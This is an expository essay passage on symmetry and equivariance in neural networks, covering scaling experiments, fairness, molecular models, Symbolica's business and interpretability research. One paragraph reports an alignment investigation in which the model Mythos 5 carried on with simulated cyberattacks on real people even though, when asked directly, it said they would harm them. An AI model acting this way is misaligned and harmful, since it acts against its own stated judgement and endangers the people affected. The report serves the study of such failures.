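*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) gives a more encouraging result. If a whole network is equivariant and its weights satisfy a certain condition, its layers must be equivariant too, even if nobody designed them that way.

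The condition is identifiability, which requires that two settings of the weights compute the same function only if they differ by a rearrangement of the hidden units. For example, one can renumber the hidden units and the weights of the next layer to match. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), one can also reverse the sign of a tanh unit and of its outgoing weights.

The proof uses the fact that an equivariant network computes the same function if we transform its input by a group element g and undo g on the output. We can absorb these two transformations into the weights of the first and last layers, which gives new weights for the same function. By identifiability, the new weights are a rearrangement of the old ones, and this rearrangement describes how the hidden units respond to g. Because it is unique, the rearrangements for different group elements compose in the same way as the elements themselves.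 They therefore form a group action on each hidden layer, and every layer is equivariant with respect to this action.

A small example is a network with one hidden unit, h = tanh(x₁ − x₂), and outputs (h, −h). Swapping the inputs reverses the sign of h, which swaps the outputs.

Some networks contain units that have no effect on the output, so the weights of those units can be arbitrary. The conclusion applies to the network with those weights set to zero, which computes the same function. Mathematicians have proved the necessary identifiability for tanh and some other functions σ. They have not proved it for deep networks that use max(0, z) or for the standard form of attention, and the theorem does not cover skip connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers. Current language models rely on attention and skip connections. The theorem also assumes exact equivariance, but networks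 that learn a symmetry from data usually have it only approximately.

Shahverdi and colleagues illustrate the result with small networks trained on CIFAR10, a standard dataset of small photographs. In the second half of training, they added a penalty for treating mirror images inconsistently. In the tanh networks, many of the 64 first-layer filters became symmetric or formed mirrored pairs, sometimes with the sign reversed. A network that used GELU, a smooth relative of max(0, z), and was trained to reproduce its input instead had many filters paired with their negatives. Because GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z, such a pair can pass a value through the layer unchanged. The same equation holds for max(0, z), and the possibility of such pairs is one of the obstacles to proving identifiability for that function.

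The theorem gives an investigator a pattern to look for, but not its meaning. The mole network consists of four copies of h, each of which receives the photograph at a different angle. Rotating the photograph by a quarter turn moves the activity of each copy to another, so every layer is equivariant. An investigator who knows this has to study only one copy, but that copy is no easier to interpret than before. Shahverdi and colleagues also point out that their theorem does not determine which group actions will appear in the hidden layers.

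### Invariance as an ethical rule

The universality results also matter for fairness. Gavranović and colleagues argue that a network with invariance to a protected class can draw inferences only from what is "orthogonal to protected class". But as the first section noted, such a network can still use correlated features such as occupation. Suppose 90 of 100 male loan applicants are engineers, but only 10 of 100 female applicants are. A network that approves only engineers is exactly invariant to a change in the recorded sex, yet it approves 90% of the men and 10% of the women. An architecture that is universal apart from this invariance can approximate any continuous function of the remaining features, including one that guesses the applicant's sex as accurately as those features allow.

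Making the features statistically orthogonal does not solve the problem. Suppose 90% of men and 10% of women are engineers, and a feature records 1 for an engineer and 0 for anyone else, minus the average for the applicant's sex. Men then have the value 0.1 or −0.9, and women 0.9 or −0.1. The average is zero for both sexes, so the feature has no correlation with sex. But each value occurs in only one sex, so a nonlinear network could use the feature to identify every applicant's sex.

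One could require the decisions themselves to be statistically independent of sex, but whether they are depends on the applicants as well as the network. If the proportion of engineers among the women changes, the same network's decisions may no longer be independent of sex. An architecture cannot guarantee independence for every population unless its decisions ignore everything that might be correlated with sex.

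A more ambitious idea is to treat moral or legal consistency as equivariance. If Anna is the thief and Boris the victim in a story about a theft, exchanging their names should exchange them in the verdict and change nothing else. This is feasible for a single pair of names, since averaging over the two versions would enforce it. The rule excludes favouritism between Anna and Boris but doesn't determine what the verdict should be, so a judge who approves of every theft also satisfies it.

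Extending the rule means deciding which other changes to a story are morally irrelevant, and that decision is much of the ethical problem. Invariances also compose. If adding one cent to the amount stolen never changes the verdict, then adding a cent repeatedly doesn't either, so the network must treat the theft of one cent and the theft of a thousand dollars alike. Exact invariance is therefore a poor model of the idea that a small difference should not matter much.

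An invariance can itself be dangerous if it makes a system ignore something that should change its behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) simulated a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people. It found that the model often went ahead even in cases where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people.

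## Built-in structure in controlled training runs and in deployed systems

A network that people can understand protects no one if engineers use a different one because it is more accurate or needs less compute. Several research groups have trained networks with and without built-in symmetry under matched conditions to compare their performance. These experiments measure accuracy and compute but not transparency, so the better-performing network may be just as hard to understand as the other.

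### Rigid bodies

In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) asked whether built-in symmetry still helps when data and computing power are plentiful. They simulated scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. A network received the position of every triangle on the objects' surfaces at two moments and had to predict their positions at a third. The correct answer is equivariant under E(3), the group of rotations, translations and reflections of three-dimensional space, provided the direction of gravity turns with the scene.

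The experiment compared an ordinary transformer with one whose channels hold geometric quantities such as positions and directions, so that moving the scene moves the prediction to match. Both networks ignored the order of the triangles and produced a single movement for each object, so neither could bend an object. Enforcing this rigidity improved accuracy substantially in early tests. The experiment therefore measured the value of adding E(3) symmetry to networks that already had other built-in constraints.

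The training budgets C ran from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Brehmer and colleagues fitted a formula for the lowest error that each design could reach with a given budget:

ordinary: 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236

By these formulas, the ordinary network's error is 2.3 times the equivariant network's at the smallest budget and 1.8 times at the largest. The exponents are uncertain enough that the ratio may be constant. The equivariant network had the lower error at every budget tested. A factor of two is a large difference, because the ordinary network needs about 13 times as much computation to halve its error.

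However, C counts only the operations in the equations. The equivariant program ran many small operations that left the processors partly idle, and training times for two networks with the same nominal budget could differ by up to a factor of ten. At the largest budget, the ordinary network would need about nine times the computation to match the equivariant one, so a tenfold difference in speed could cancel all of this advantage. Better software might recover some of the lost speed.

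A second experiment kept training compute at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the training set from 2 million to 200 billion unique tokens, with one token per triangle. Training on the smallest set repeated every example about 600,000 times. Without data augmentation, which randomly moves or rotates each example every time it is used, the equivariant network's lead grew as the data shrank. With augmentation and thousands of passes through the data, the ordinary transformer became about as data-efficient as the equivariant one. On the largest set, where each example was used only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network stayed ahead.

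### A lead that grows

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* that the advantage from symmetry grew with scale, whereas a roughly constant ratio suggests a fixed advantage. They trained networks on up to 34 million examples to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom. All four designs passed messages between nearby atoms but represented geometry differently. The error fell as a power of the training computation, and the last column is calculated from the exponent.

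| Network | How it represents geometry | Exponent | Extra computation to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | raw relative positions, no rotation symmetry | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | vectors | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | higher-order tensors | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

The slopes also improved from the unconstrained network to the higher-order designs when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured hours of processor time, which answers the objection about running speed for these designs. They then tested augmentation by training the unconstrained network on randomly rotated molecules for 100 passes over 1% of the data. The rotations prevented overfitting but left the exponent at about 0.14, and the gap between this network and eSEN kept growing. Adding a penalty for errors on five rotated copies of each molecule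 made training require six times as much computation and did not change the exponent.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Ten times as much data cut the error of EquiformerV2, an equivariant network, by about 43%, and a transformer's by about 11%.

Most of this improvement must come from something other than the symmetry guarantee, because EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotations, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. One candidate is the kind of quantity that a network can pass between atoms. Higher-order tensors can describe things that plain numbers and vectors cannot, such as a stretch along one axis and a squeeze along another. Raising the highest order in eSEN from 2 to 4 also improved its exponent. Symmetry determines how such tensors must transform, which makes them usable, but a designer still has to choose to include them.

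The results also cover a limited range. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested only models that fit on one processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, and they left out ordinary transformers because training was unstable. Some patterns also differ between tasks. With ten times the budget, the ordinary transformer should be about twice as large and the equivariant one nearly five times as large, according to Brehmer and colleagues' fit. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that all their designs should grow roughly threefold.

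### Learning a symmetry from data

An ordinary network can also learn a symmetry that nobody built in. Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, measured how quickly this happens. They rotated a molecule, ran the network, and rotated the prediction back. An equivariant network gives the same answer for every rotation, while an ordinary network's answers vary.

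Suppose the correct value is 2 and a network predicts 3 and 5 for two rotations of the same input. The squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. The average prediction, 4, has a squared error of 4. The remaining 1 comes from the disagreement between the predictions, so imperfect symmetry accounts for 20% of the error. Averaging the predictions over rotations, as the mole network in the first section does, would remove only that 20%.

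On three molecular tasks, this share fell to 2% or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, which took minutes. For EScAIP, a network that predicts atomic forces without built-in rotation symmetry, the share fell to 0.1% a quarter of the way through the first pass over 950,000 examples. Shen and colleagues attribute the speed to the symmetry being much easier to learn than the forces. But when EScAIP trained on only 500 or 5,000 molecules, its symmetry error kept rising later in training. And Proteína, which generates protein backbones from noise, still had a share of about 6% at one noise level after a million steps.

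Shen and colleagues report that equivariant networks can be 10 to 100 times slower, and conclude that ordinary ones may reach a lower error for the same processor time. This need not contradict Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, because the two studies measure different things. The 2% is the share of the error that would be removed by making a trained network symmetric. It does not show whether a network built from equivariant parts would have reduced the other 98%, though the exponents for atomic forces suggest that some such networks do. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also averaged the unconstrained network's predictions over rotations, which reduced the error by a constant factor but did not change the exponent.

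A share of 0.1% is also very different from zero for anyone who wants a guarantee, because it is an average over test molecules. A network could violate the symmetry badly on one molecule in ten thousand without raising the average much, whereas a proof that the network respects the symmetry would rule out such exceptions.

The proof has to apply to the program that runs, however, and a pixel grid can break a symmetry that holds in the equations. Suppose a network shortens a row of four pixels by keeping the first and third. It turns (0, 1, 0, 1) into (0, 0). Shifting the row by one pixel gives (1, 0, 1, 0), which becomes (1, 1). The shift should only have moved the pattern, but it changed the pixel values, an effect called aliasing. Rotations have a similar problem, because a quarter turn maps a cubic grid onto itself but an eighth of a turn does not. When Shen and colleagues tested a network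 that represents molecules on such a grid, they used only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees.

Aliasing can break equivariance in convolutional networks, the standard example of built-in symmetry. In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) measured how the outputs of hundreds of trained image networks change under very small transformations of the input. They traced many violations of equivariance to aliasing in common layers, including the nonlinearities. Larger and more accurate networks tended to be more equivariant whatever their architecture, and some trained transformers were more equivariant than convolutional networks.

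### Why AlphaFold 3 dropped equivariance

AlphaFold 3 is the best-known system whose designers removed a built-in symmetry. It predicts how proteins, DNA, drugs and other molecules fit together. AlphaFold 2 described a protein using a frame of reference attached to each amino acid, which made its final stage equivariant to rotations. AlphaFold 3 instead uses diffusion without equivariant processing, starting with random atomic coordinates and removing the noise step by step.

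In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) explain that they left rotation symmetry out of the architecture mainly to simplify it, since the new system did not need it. They had already found that removing most of the complexity from AlphaFold 2's final stage reduced accuracy only modestly. Frames designed for amino acids were also awkward to extend to arbitrary molecules.

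On a test of 428 protein–ligand structures, AlphaFold 3 greatly outperformed traditional docking programs, even though those programs used information from the solved structures. A leading system can therefore do without built-in rotation symmetry, but the redesign also changed many other things, so the result doesn't show that the symmetry would have made AlphaFold 3 worse.

Joshi's *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?* suggests why diffusion models can still work when transformers replace equivariant networks. If a model receives the same noisy molecule in two orientations and produces two different structures, both may be acceptable if each is physically plausible. The intermediate steps are noise and have no physical meaning to preserve. Transformers also suit current processors much better than equivariant networks, so engineers can train them for many more steps within the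 same budget.

Building in some symmetries would even do harm. A diffusion model that was exactly equivariant to reflections would generate a protein and its mirror image equally often, unless the input distinguished them. But living cells build their proteins almost entirely from amino acids of one handedness.

Removing the symmetry left a theoretical gap in the training method, according to *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, which describes an open counterpart to AlphaFold 3. During training, AlphaFold 3's predicted structure is rotated to match the correct one before the error is calculated. A network could therefore always produce the correct shape in one fixed orientation and have almost no training error. But generation moves the atoms part of the way from their current positions towards the predicted ones, so the two orientations have to agree. For example,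 if two atoms are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and the network predicts the same pair rotated by 180 degrees, moving each atom halfway to its predicted position puts both at (0, 0). AlphaFold 3's accuracy suggests that training does not usually find such a solution, but the loss does not exclude it. An equivariant network could not keep its predictions in one fixed orientation, because they would rotate with its input.

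### Forces that must conserve energy

Networks that simulate moving atoms must meet a stricter requirement. The network calculates the forces, the program moves the atoms a tiny distance, and the cycle repeats, often millions of times. Physical forces between atoms conserve energy, so an atom that travels around a closed path while the others stay still gains no net energy from them. If the predicted forces lack this property, small errors can accumulate.

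Suppose an atom of mass 1 circles a fixed centre at a distance of 1, held by a force of 1, so its kinetic energy is 0.5. The network adds a sideways error of (−0.01y, 0.01x) when the atom is at (x, y). The error is only 1% of the force, but it always pushes the atom along its path. Over one lap it adds 0.01 × 2π, or about 0.063 units of energy, an eighth of the atom's original kinetic energy. The simulated atom keeps speeding up for no physical reason. In a large simulation, the material would heat up, and any melting point or reaction rate calculated from it would be unreliable.

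Rotation symmetry does not prevent this. The error is (0, 0.01) at (1, 0) and (−0.01, 0) at (0, 1), so it rotates by a quarter turn when the position does. The faulty force is exactly equivariant to rotations of the plane. In three dimensions, an equivariant network can fail in a similar way once three or more atoms interact.

The remedy is to have the network predict a single energy E for the whole arrangement of atoms and to calculate the forces as −∇E, which points in the direction in which the energy falls fastest. The work done round any closed path is then zero, whatever weights the network learns. If E is also invariant to rotations, the forces are automatically equivariant. These guarantees are useful in practice, but the predicted energy can still be wrong, since a network that made every chemical bond twice as stiff as it should be would still conserve energy.

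Guaranteeing energy conservation takes extra computation. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained their networks to predict forces directly because this scales better, so even their equivariant networks did not conserve energy by construction. They describe a compromise in which engineers first train a network to predict forces directly, then remove the force output and fine-tune the network to derive forces from its energy. Most of the training then takes less computation, and the finished simulator still conserves energy by construction.

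Designers of force models still disagree about whether to build in rotation symmetry. Joshi names the equivariant networks MACE and UMA as leading examples and argues that equivariance helps a network learn a smooth energy surface. Researchers at Orbital Materials, whose Orb model is not equivariant, replied that smoothness does not require equivariance, and Joshi accepted that this might be right. EScAIP is not equivariant either. Work on equivariant force models continued through 2026. *BranchIP* (October 2026) concerns equivariant computation that adapts to its input, and cites a July 2026 paper on fast equivariant foundation models.

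### Symbolica

Symbolica, founded in 2022 by former Tesla engineer George Morgan, made the largest commercial investment in categorical deep learning. The investor Vinod Khosla provided $2 million. Gavranović and Lessard, who led research there, described the company's early years in a comment on Baez's *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists* (2024). The company first tried to make learning more efficient by rewriting hypergraphs, which are graphs whose edges can join more than two nodes. That approach proved unviable. Around November 2023 the company turned to categorical deep learning, and its researchers began the position paper with Google DeepMind.

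The investment came after this change of direction. The company launched publicly on 9 April 2024, according to Goldman (2024) in *Vinod Khosla is betting on a former Tesla autopilot engineer who quit*. Tong reports in *Symbolica raises $31 million to develop AI systems to compete with OpenAI* that Khosla's firm led the new round and that Morgan expected to launch a coding assistant in early 2025. Gavranović and Lessard attributed the investment partly to the theory and partly to separate engineering work on a new kind of text model.

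Morgan told VentureBeat that describing an architecture also describes what it is learning, and called this "a one-way ticket to interpretability". The mole network is a counterexample, because its architecture has an exact description but the network is still opaque. Semafor's *Early OpenAI investor bets on alternative Sam Altman’s approach to AI* reported a hope for AI with "guardrails and rules baked in from the beginning". Symbolica's website still made a similar promise in August 2026, describing the company's models as "providing provable invariants of model behavior under all conditions". The page does not specify an invariant or cite a proof, so the claim is hard to assess.

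The company's partnership with its category theorists did not last. Baez wrote in February 2025 that Morgan still wanted to pursue hypergraphs, that he had fired some of the theorists after continued disagreements, and that another had resigned. Nondisclosure agreements prevent the theorists from discussing what happened, so outsiders cannot tell whether the research failed or the company gave up on it early.

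Symbolica has since released Agentica, a framework for building AI agents that write and run code. It works with other companies' language models. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) reports results on visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Agentica raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 79.03% to 85.28% and the cost per puzzle from $3.81 to $6.94. It raised the older Opus 4.5's score from 28.15% to 49.58%.

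The gain was much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. In Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Opus 4.6 scored 36.08% at a cost of $1,005 with Agentica, compared with about 0.2% and $8,900 without it. But ARC Prize's later report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, finds that once a newer frontier model has worked out a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

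These results show that Agentica is useful, but they do not test categorical deep learning, because the large transformers that Symbolica set out to replace still do the reasoning. The company presents types and composition as the link to category theory, and types do provide a limited guarantee. In the puzzle agent, every final answer must contain a program and an explanation of how it works. The type check ensures that both are text, but not that the explanation is true.

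Symbolica's *Introducing Agentica* (2026) offers the Agentica framework to the public for tasks such as finding designer sample sales in London. Every post on Symbolica's blog from December 2025 to March 2026 is about Agentica. In June 2026 Symbolica still described a "proprietary non-LLM categorical architecture" as the centre of its research. It wanted this architecture to write provably correct programs, but said it had not yet solved the general problem and that "success is not guaranteed".

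### The bitter lesson

In *Any thoughts on Symbolica?*, an internet forum discussion, one commenter bet against commercial success, citing the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's 2019 argument that methods with built-in human knowledge tend to lose in the long run to general methods that can use more computing power. The commenter doubted that a system could succeed by learning only clean abstractions that fit together neatly. Someone in the thread also noted that structured methods have a poor record on tasks with messy boundaries, including many kinds of classification.

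Another commenter replied that the lesson doesn't strictly apply, because it favours learning and Symbolica's approach still learns. This is correct about categorical deep learning in general, where training still sets the weights. But the commenter added that the method must be able to use more computation effectively, and whether it can do so depends on the structure.

Permutation symmetry meets the condition easily. As Shen and colleagues point out, building it into a transformer adds almost no computation, so it is standard for unordered data. Rotation symmetry takes much more computation on current hardware. The extra computation has been worthwhile in several force models, but AlphaFold 3's designers found that they did not need rotation symmetry. Sutton's argument therefore works better as a warning about computational demands than as a reason to expect all built-in structure to lose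 to general methods.

In another comment on Baez's 2024 post, Gavranović argued instead that transformers learn group symmetries from data but fail to learn structured recursion, the kind of computation that folds and Mealy machines describe. If so, categorical deep learning has most to offer beyond symmetry, and the scaling studies provide little evidence about it because they compare networks that respect rotations with networks that do not. The closest evidence is still the gain from better-matched wiring on textbook algorithms.

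## What researchers find inside networks with symmetry

The earliest detailed evidence on whether symmetry makes a trained network easier to read comes from a group led by Christopher Olah. Gavranović and colleagues count Olah's 2015 conjecture among the origins of their programme. His group looked inside a network that nobody had designed with rotation in mind.

### Ten copies of a curve detector

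InceptionV1 is a convolutional network that classifies photographs, so its architecture builds in symmetry under shifts but not rotations. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found that one of its layers has ten neurons that respond to curves, each preferring a different orientation. (A neuron here is one channel, which the network computes at every position in the image.) As a picture of a curve rotates, the response passes from one neuron to the next. The ten neurons are therefore approximately equivariant to rotation, meaning that rotating the input rearranges their outputs.

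The weights have the same symmetry. Let W(a → b) be the weights from neuron a to neuron b in the next layer, and let T be a rotation that carries each neuron to another member of its family. Then, approximately,

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where the small grid of weights on the right is a rotated copy of the one on the left. Shifts impose the same rule on a convolution, with position in place of orientation.

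Suppose one layer has curve detectors in four orientations, a quarter turn apart, and the next layer has four more. There are 16 grids of weights between them. If the symmetry is exact, a researcher can study the four grids that feed one detector and rotate them to get the other 12. With ten orientations in each layer, the researcher would study ten grids instead of 100. In an example from Olah and colleagues, curve detectors in the earlier layer excite a later detector with the same orientation and inhibit one with the opposite orientation.

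Olah and colleagues compare this to finding the same function copied throughout a computer program, which a reader needs to understand only once. They did not measure how much work this saves. Convolution already spares researchers from studying tens of thousands of shifted copies of each feature, and Olah and colleagues hoped that the right equivariant architecture might remove "another order of magnitude" of complexity from the early layers. They also caution that someone has to find the families, which can take a lot of searching, and that one member may have slightly different wiring or a small exception that a researcher who studied only the other members would miss.

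The symmetry also did not show that the neurons detect curves. To establish this for one of the ten, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (*Curve Detectors*, 2020) generated images that excite it, drew artificial curves, and sorted more than 800 photographs by hand. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its average activation. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. Tiny changes to a drawn curve could also alter the response dramatically, so "curve detector" describes the neuron well but incompletely.

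In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the same group worked out from the weights how the network detects curves, then built artificial curve neurons by hand. The artificial neurons responded to curves of many sizes and orientations much as the originals did. This is strong evidence of a mechanism people can understand in a network with no built-in rotation symmetry.

### A network with forced rotations

Olah and colleagues then built rotational symmetry into a network loosely based on InceptionV1, forcing half of its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to be rotation-invariant. After training, the network had learned recognisable versions of several neuron families from InceptionV1, including detectors for curves, object boundaries and the direction in which fur parts. They had expected such families to form, so the result supports their reading of InceptionV1.

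It also shows that enforcing the symmetry can reduce the number of distinct features, since each rotating family needs only one explanation. But people still had to look at each feature and work out what it detected. Nobody had tuned the network, so its test accuracy was "abysmal", and a well-tuned version might need features that are harder to recognise. The experiment also did not measure how long it takes to understand either network.

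*Naturally Occurring Equivariance* reports families of transformed copies in every network studied that was trained on natural images. The theorem of Shahverdi and colleagues gives conditions under which an equivariant network must have equivariant layers. *Algebraic Priors for Approximately Equivariant Networks* (2025) reports that when networks learned a symmetry with two elements, their hidden layers tended to consist of pairs of directions that the symmetry swaps, like the two pixels in the earlier example. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) tracks how equivariance grows layer by layer in convolutional networks, transformers and two other designs.

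### Features that no single neuron holds

None of the ten curve detectors in the family responded strongly to curves in certain orientations, and other neurons responded to curves in two very different orientations. Many researchers now think that networks use combinations of neurons to store more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition and would make the individual neuron the wrong unit to study.

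A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes the list x of activations in one layer and rewrites it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction from a learned dictionary, and almost all the strengths f are zero for any one input. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct x accurately with few active features. A person can then try to name a feature by looking at the images that activate it.

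Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used this method on the early layers and found more curve detectors, which filled several of the gaps. The method split a "double curve" neuron mainly into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature, which shrank as Gorton required greater sparsity. The family that researchers had studied most closely was therefore incomplete, and they could not have found the missing members by examining one neuron at a time.

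Gorton also automated the search for families. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), each dictionary entry has 32 blocks, which describe the layer's response to an image in 16 rotations and their mirror images. Two features belong to the same family if rearranging the blocks of one gives the other. The resulting clusters largely matched the families that people had found by hand. The blocks also show a feature's symmetry, since a line looks the same after half a turn, while a curve has to make a full turn. The method removes much of the searching, but a person still has to name the clusters.

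### Equivariant sparse autoencoders

Ordinary sparse autoencoders can learn redundant features from symmetric data. If a network's activations change when an image turns, the autoencoder may need four dictionary entries for one shape in four orientations. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025) trains an autoencoder that gives all four images the same features. A separately learned matrix M describes how a quarter turn changes the activations, so multiplying a reconstruction by M once, twice or three times gives the reconstructions for the other three orientations.

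Erdogan and Lucic first tested artificial data whose true features they knew. Each input was a list of 16 numbers, made by adding features from a set of 8, 16, 18 or 32. In sets of more than 16, the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular, so the features interfere with one another. They compared three equivariant versions with five alternatives: ordinary autoencoders and a variant called Archetypal, each at normal and four times normal width, and Gorton's crosscoder. As the number of features increased, the equivariant versions did better at recovering the true features and at detecting which were active.

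They did this despite reconstructing the inputs less accurately. Erdogan and Lucic suggest that the other autoencoders reconstruct better because they learn directions that match no true feature but help to rebuild many different inputs. Low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is right. High error still matters when looking for hidden behaviour, because the behaviour may be in the part that the explanation leaves out.

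Recovery was incomplete even here, where the features are known and the symmetry is exactly right. In a harder variant, each feature had a random reference orientation. One equivariant version recovered 16 features with an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to the true directions, where 1 is perfect, and 32 features with 0.77. A classifier that could use only the best-matching entry for each feature had an F1 score of 0.73 with 16 features and 0.45 with 32. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.

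The other tests used five trained networks: two small ones that reproduce drawings of shapes, a general-purpose image transformer, a large model for galaxies, and another for blood cells. Quarter turns changed the activations almost linearly. For the small convolutional network, M accounted for 99.3% of the variance in the rotated activations, compared with 17.6% under the assumption that the activations stayed the same. For the blood-cell model, the figures were 88.3% and 77.7%.

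Each drawing contained four shapes, one in each quadrant. Erdogan and Lucic trained classifiers on the autoencoders' reconstructions to answer 180 yes-or-no questions about the drawings. The table gives average F1 scores under rotations and flips for one equivariant version with eight active features, using reconstructions from the eight most relevant features.

| Does the drawing contain a given shape | Ordinary | Ordinary, four times as wide | Equivariant |
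|---|---|---|---|
| anywhere, in any orientation? | 0.805 | 0.780 | 0.849 |
| in a given orientation? | 0.521 | 0.485 | 0.810 |
| in a given quadrant? | 0.507 | 0.494 | 0.531 |
| in a given quadrant and orientation? | 0.373 | 0.353 | 0.571 |

Across all settings in the full results, the best equivariant version outperformed the ordinary autoencoders in 79 of 80 comparisons. The largest gains were on questions about orientation, but these may overstate the improvement because the method needs the drawing's rotation angle to turn a reconstruction back to the drawing's actual orientation, and the ordinary autoencoders do not receive that angle. The gain was much smaller on questions about whether a shape appears at all.

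This objection does not apply to the galaxy and blood-cell tests, where the classifiers used only the features that stay the same under rotation. They sorted galaxies into four classes and blood cells into 18. The equivariant autoencoders again gave the most accurate classifiers, and on galaxies these were as accurate as a classifier that used the network's full activations. But the equivariant autoencoders generally produced worse reconstructions than ordinary ones.

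These results favour building symmetry into the tool that explains a network. They provide no direct evidence for building it into the network itself, because none of the five networks was equivariant by design. Erdogan and Lucic point out that an equivariant architecture would have one clear advantage, because its designer would know exactly how the activations transform and would not need to estimate M. The scores measure how useful the features are to a classifier, but a person might still be unable to say what those features mean.

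### Testing an explanation with a known symmetry

A network's built-in symmetry can reveal faulty explanations of its output. If a network always gives the same answer for a photograph and a shifted copy, an explanation that highlights the important pixels should shift with the photograph, while one that lists the concepts present should stay the same. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) turned this into a test in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* and applied it to networks for heart traces, molecules, three-dimensional shapes, text and images.

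Several popular methods failed. In one example, a network's confidence that a picture showed a T-shirt stayed exactly the same when the picture was shifted, but a method called Gradient Shap highlighted different parts of the shirt. Such methods measure how important a pixel is by replacing it with a baseline value, and Gradient Shap uses random baselines.

For example, suppose a network adds two pixels, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂, and we measure each pixel's importance by how much the output falls when we replace that pixel with its value in the baseline (0, 4). For the image (3, 5), the importances are 3 and 1. Swapping the pixels should swap the importances to 1 and 3, but the method gives 5 and −1 for (5, 3). The network treats the pixels identically, so the discrepancy comes entirely from the baseline. With the baseline (0, 0), the importances are 3 and 5 for the first image and 5 and 3 for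 the second.

Passing the test proves much less, because a method that assigns every pixel the same importance, whatever the network and the image, also passes. Crabbé and van der Schaar also prove that averaging an explanation over all the symmetries makes it invariant, however bad it was before. Suppose the mole network is given a "ruler detector" whose answer for each photograph is a coin toss. Averaging its answers over the four quarter turns produces a detector that passes the test but still can't detect rulers.

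The test is also much less informative when a network has only learned a symmetry approximately. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + 0.001·sin(10,000x₁)

Swapping the pixels changes the output by at most 0.002, but the slope with respect to x₁ ranges from −9 to 11, while the slope with respect to x₂ is always 1. An explanation based on slopes would treat the two pixels very differently, and it would describe the function correctly. Crabbé and van der Schaar observed something similar in an image network whose predictions stayed almost invariant during training while its slopes lost their equivariance. A practical reason to build in exact symmetry is that an investigator can then attribute an explanation's failure to respect the symmetry to the explanation method rather than the network.

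### Looking for the algorithm

Graph networks come closer to the wider ambitions of categorical deep learning, because their wiring can match an algorithm as well as a symmetry. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) examines a graph network that had learned two steps of the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm. Each node took the minimum over its incoming messages, as the algorithm does. Training used a few small graphs and a penalty on weight size, which pushes unnecessary weights towards zero.

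He and colleagues isolated a circuit of ten connections from a network with 18,240. On test graphs of up to 200 nodes, the circuit alone had an error of 0.0545, slightly below the full network's 0.0578. Removing it raised the error to about 21,871. The circuit matched the smallest one that could carry out the Bellman–Ford algorithm, according to earlier theoretical work by Nerem and colleagues. They had also proved that a suitably designed network trained with such a penalty must learn the algorithm. This is probably the best case for interpretability by construction, since the architecture and the training method together produced a mechanism that a person can read.

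The circuit's small size depended on the penalty as well as the wiring. The network already performed well on the test graphs after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but the circuit responsible was then much larger. It shrank to its final form over roughly 2,000 more passes, as the penalty removed connections. Stopping training when the accuracy levelled off would have produced an equally accurate network that was harder to interpret.

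He and colleagues then trained a network to find shortest distances and also to decide whether each node was reachable from the source. It scored 100% on reachability. The usual method is to spread outwards from the source and mark every node on the way, but the circuit instead computed

2.6463 − 0.2927·d

where d is the network's internal measure of distance. A positive result means "reachable", so the formula would misclassify a reachable node if d exceeded about 9. The large test set had not revealed this shortcut, although its graphs were very different from the training graphs. The architecture suited both algorithms, and training still found a way to skip one of them.

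In a larger network for seven graph algorithms, He and colleagues found circuits that used under 1% of the 99,712 connections. Algorithms that need similar information shared parts of their circuits. But hundreds of connections are far harder to read than ten, and the network was often wrong, with a test accuracy of 36% on depth-first search.

In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) wrote textbook algorithms directly into the weights of a graph attention network, which learns how strongly each neighbour influences a node. In their smallest version of Bellman–Ford, each node stores four numbers, whose meanings are known because the researchers assigned them: its distance, whether the search has reached it, the previous node on the path and its own label.

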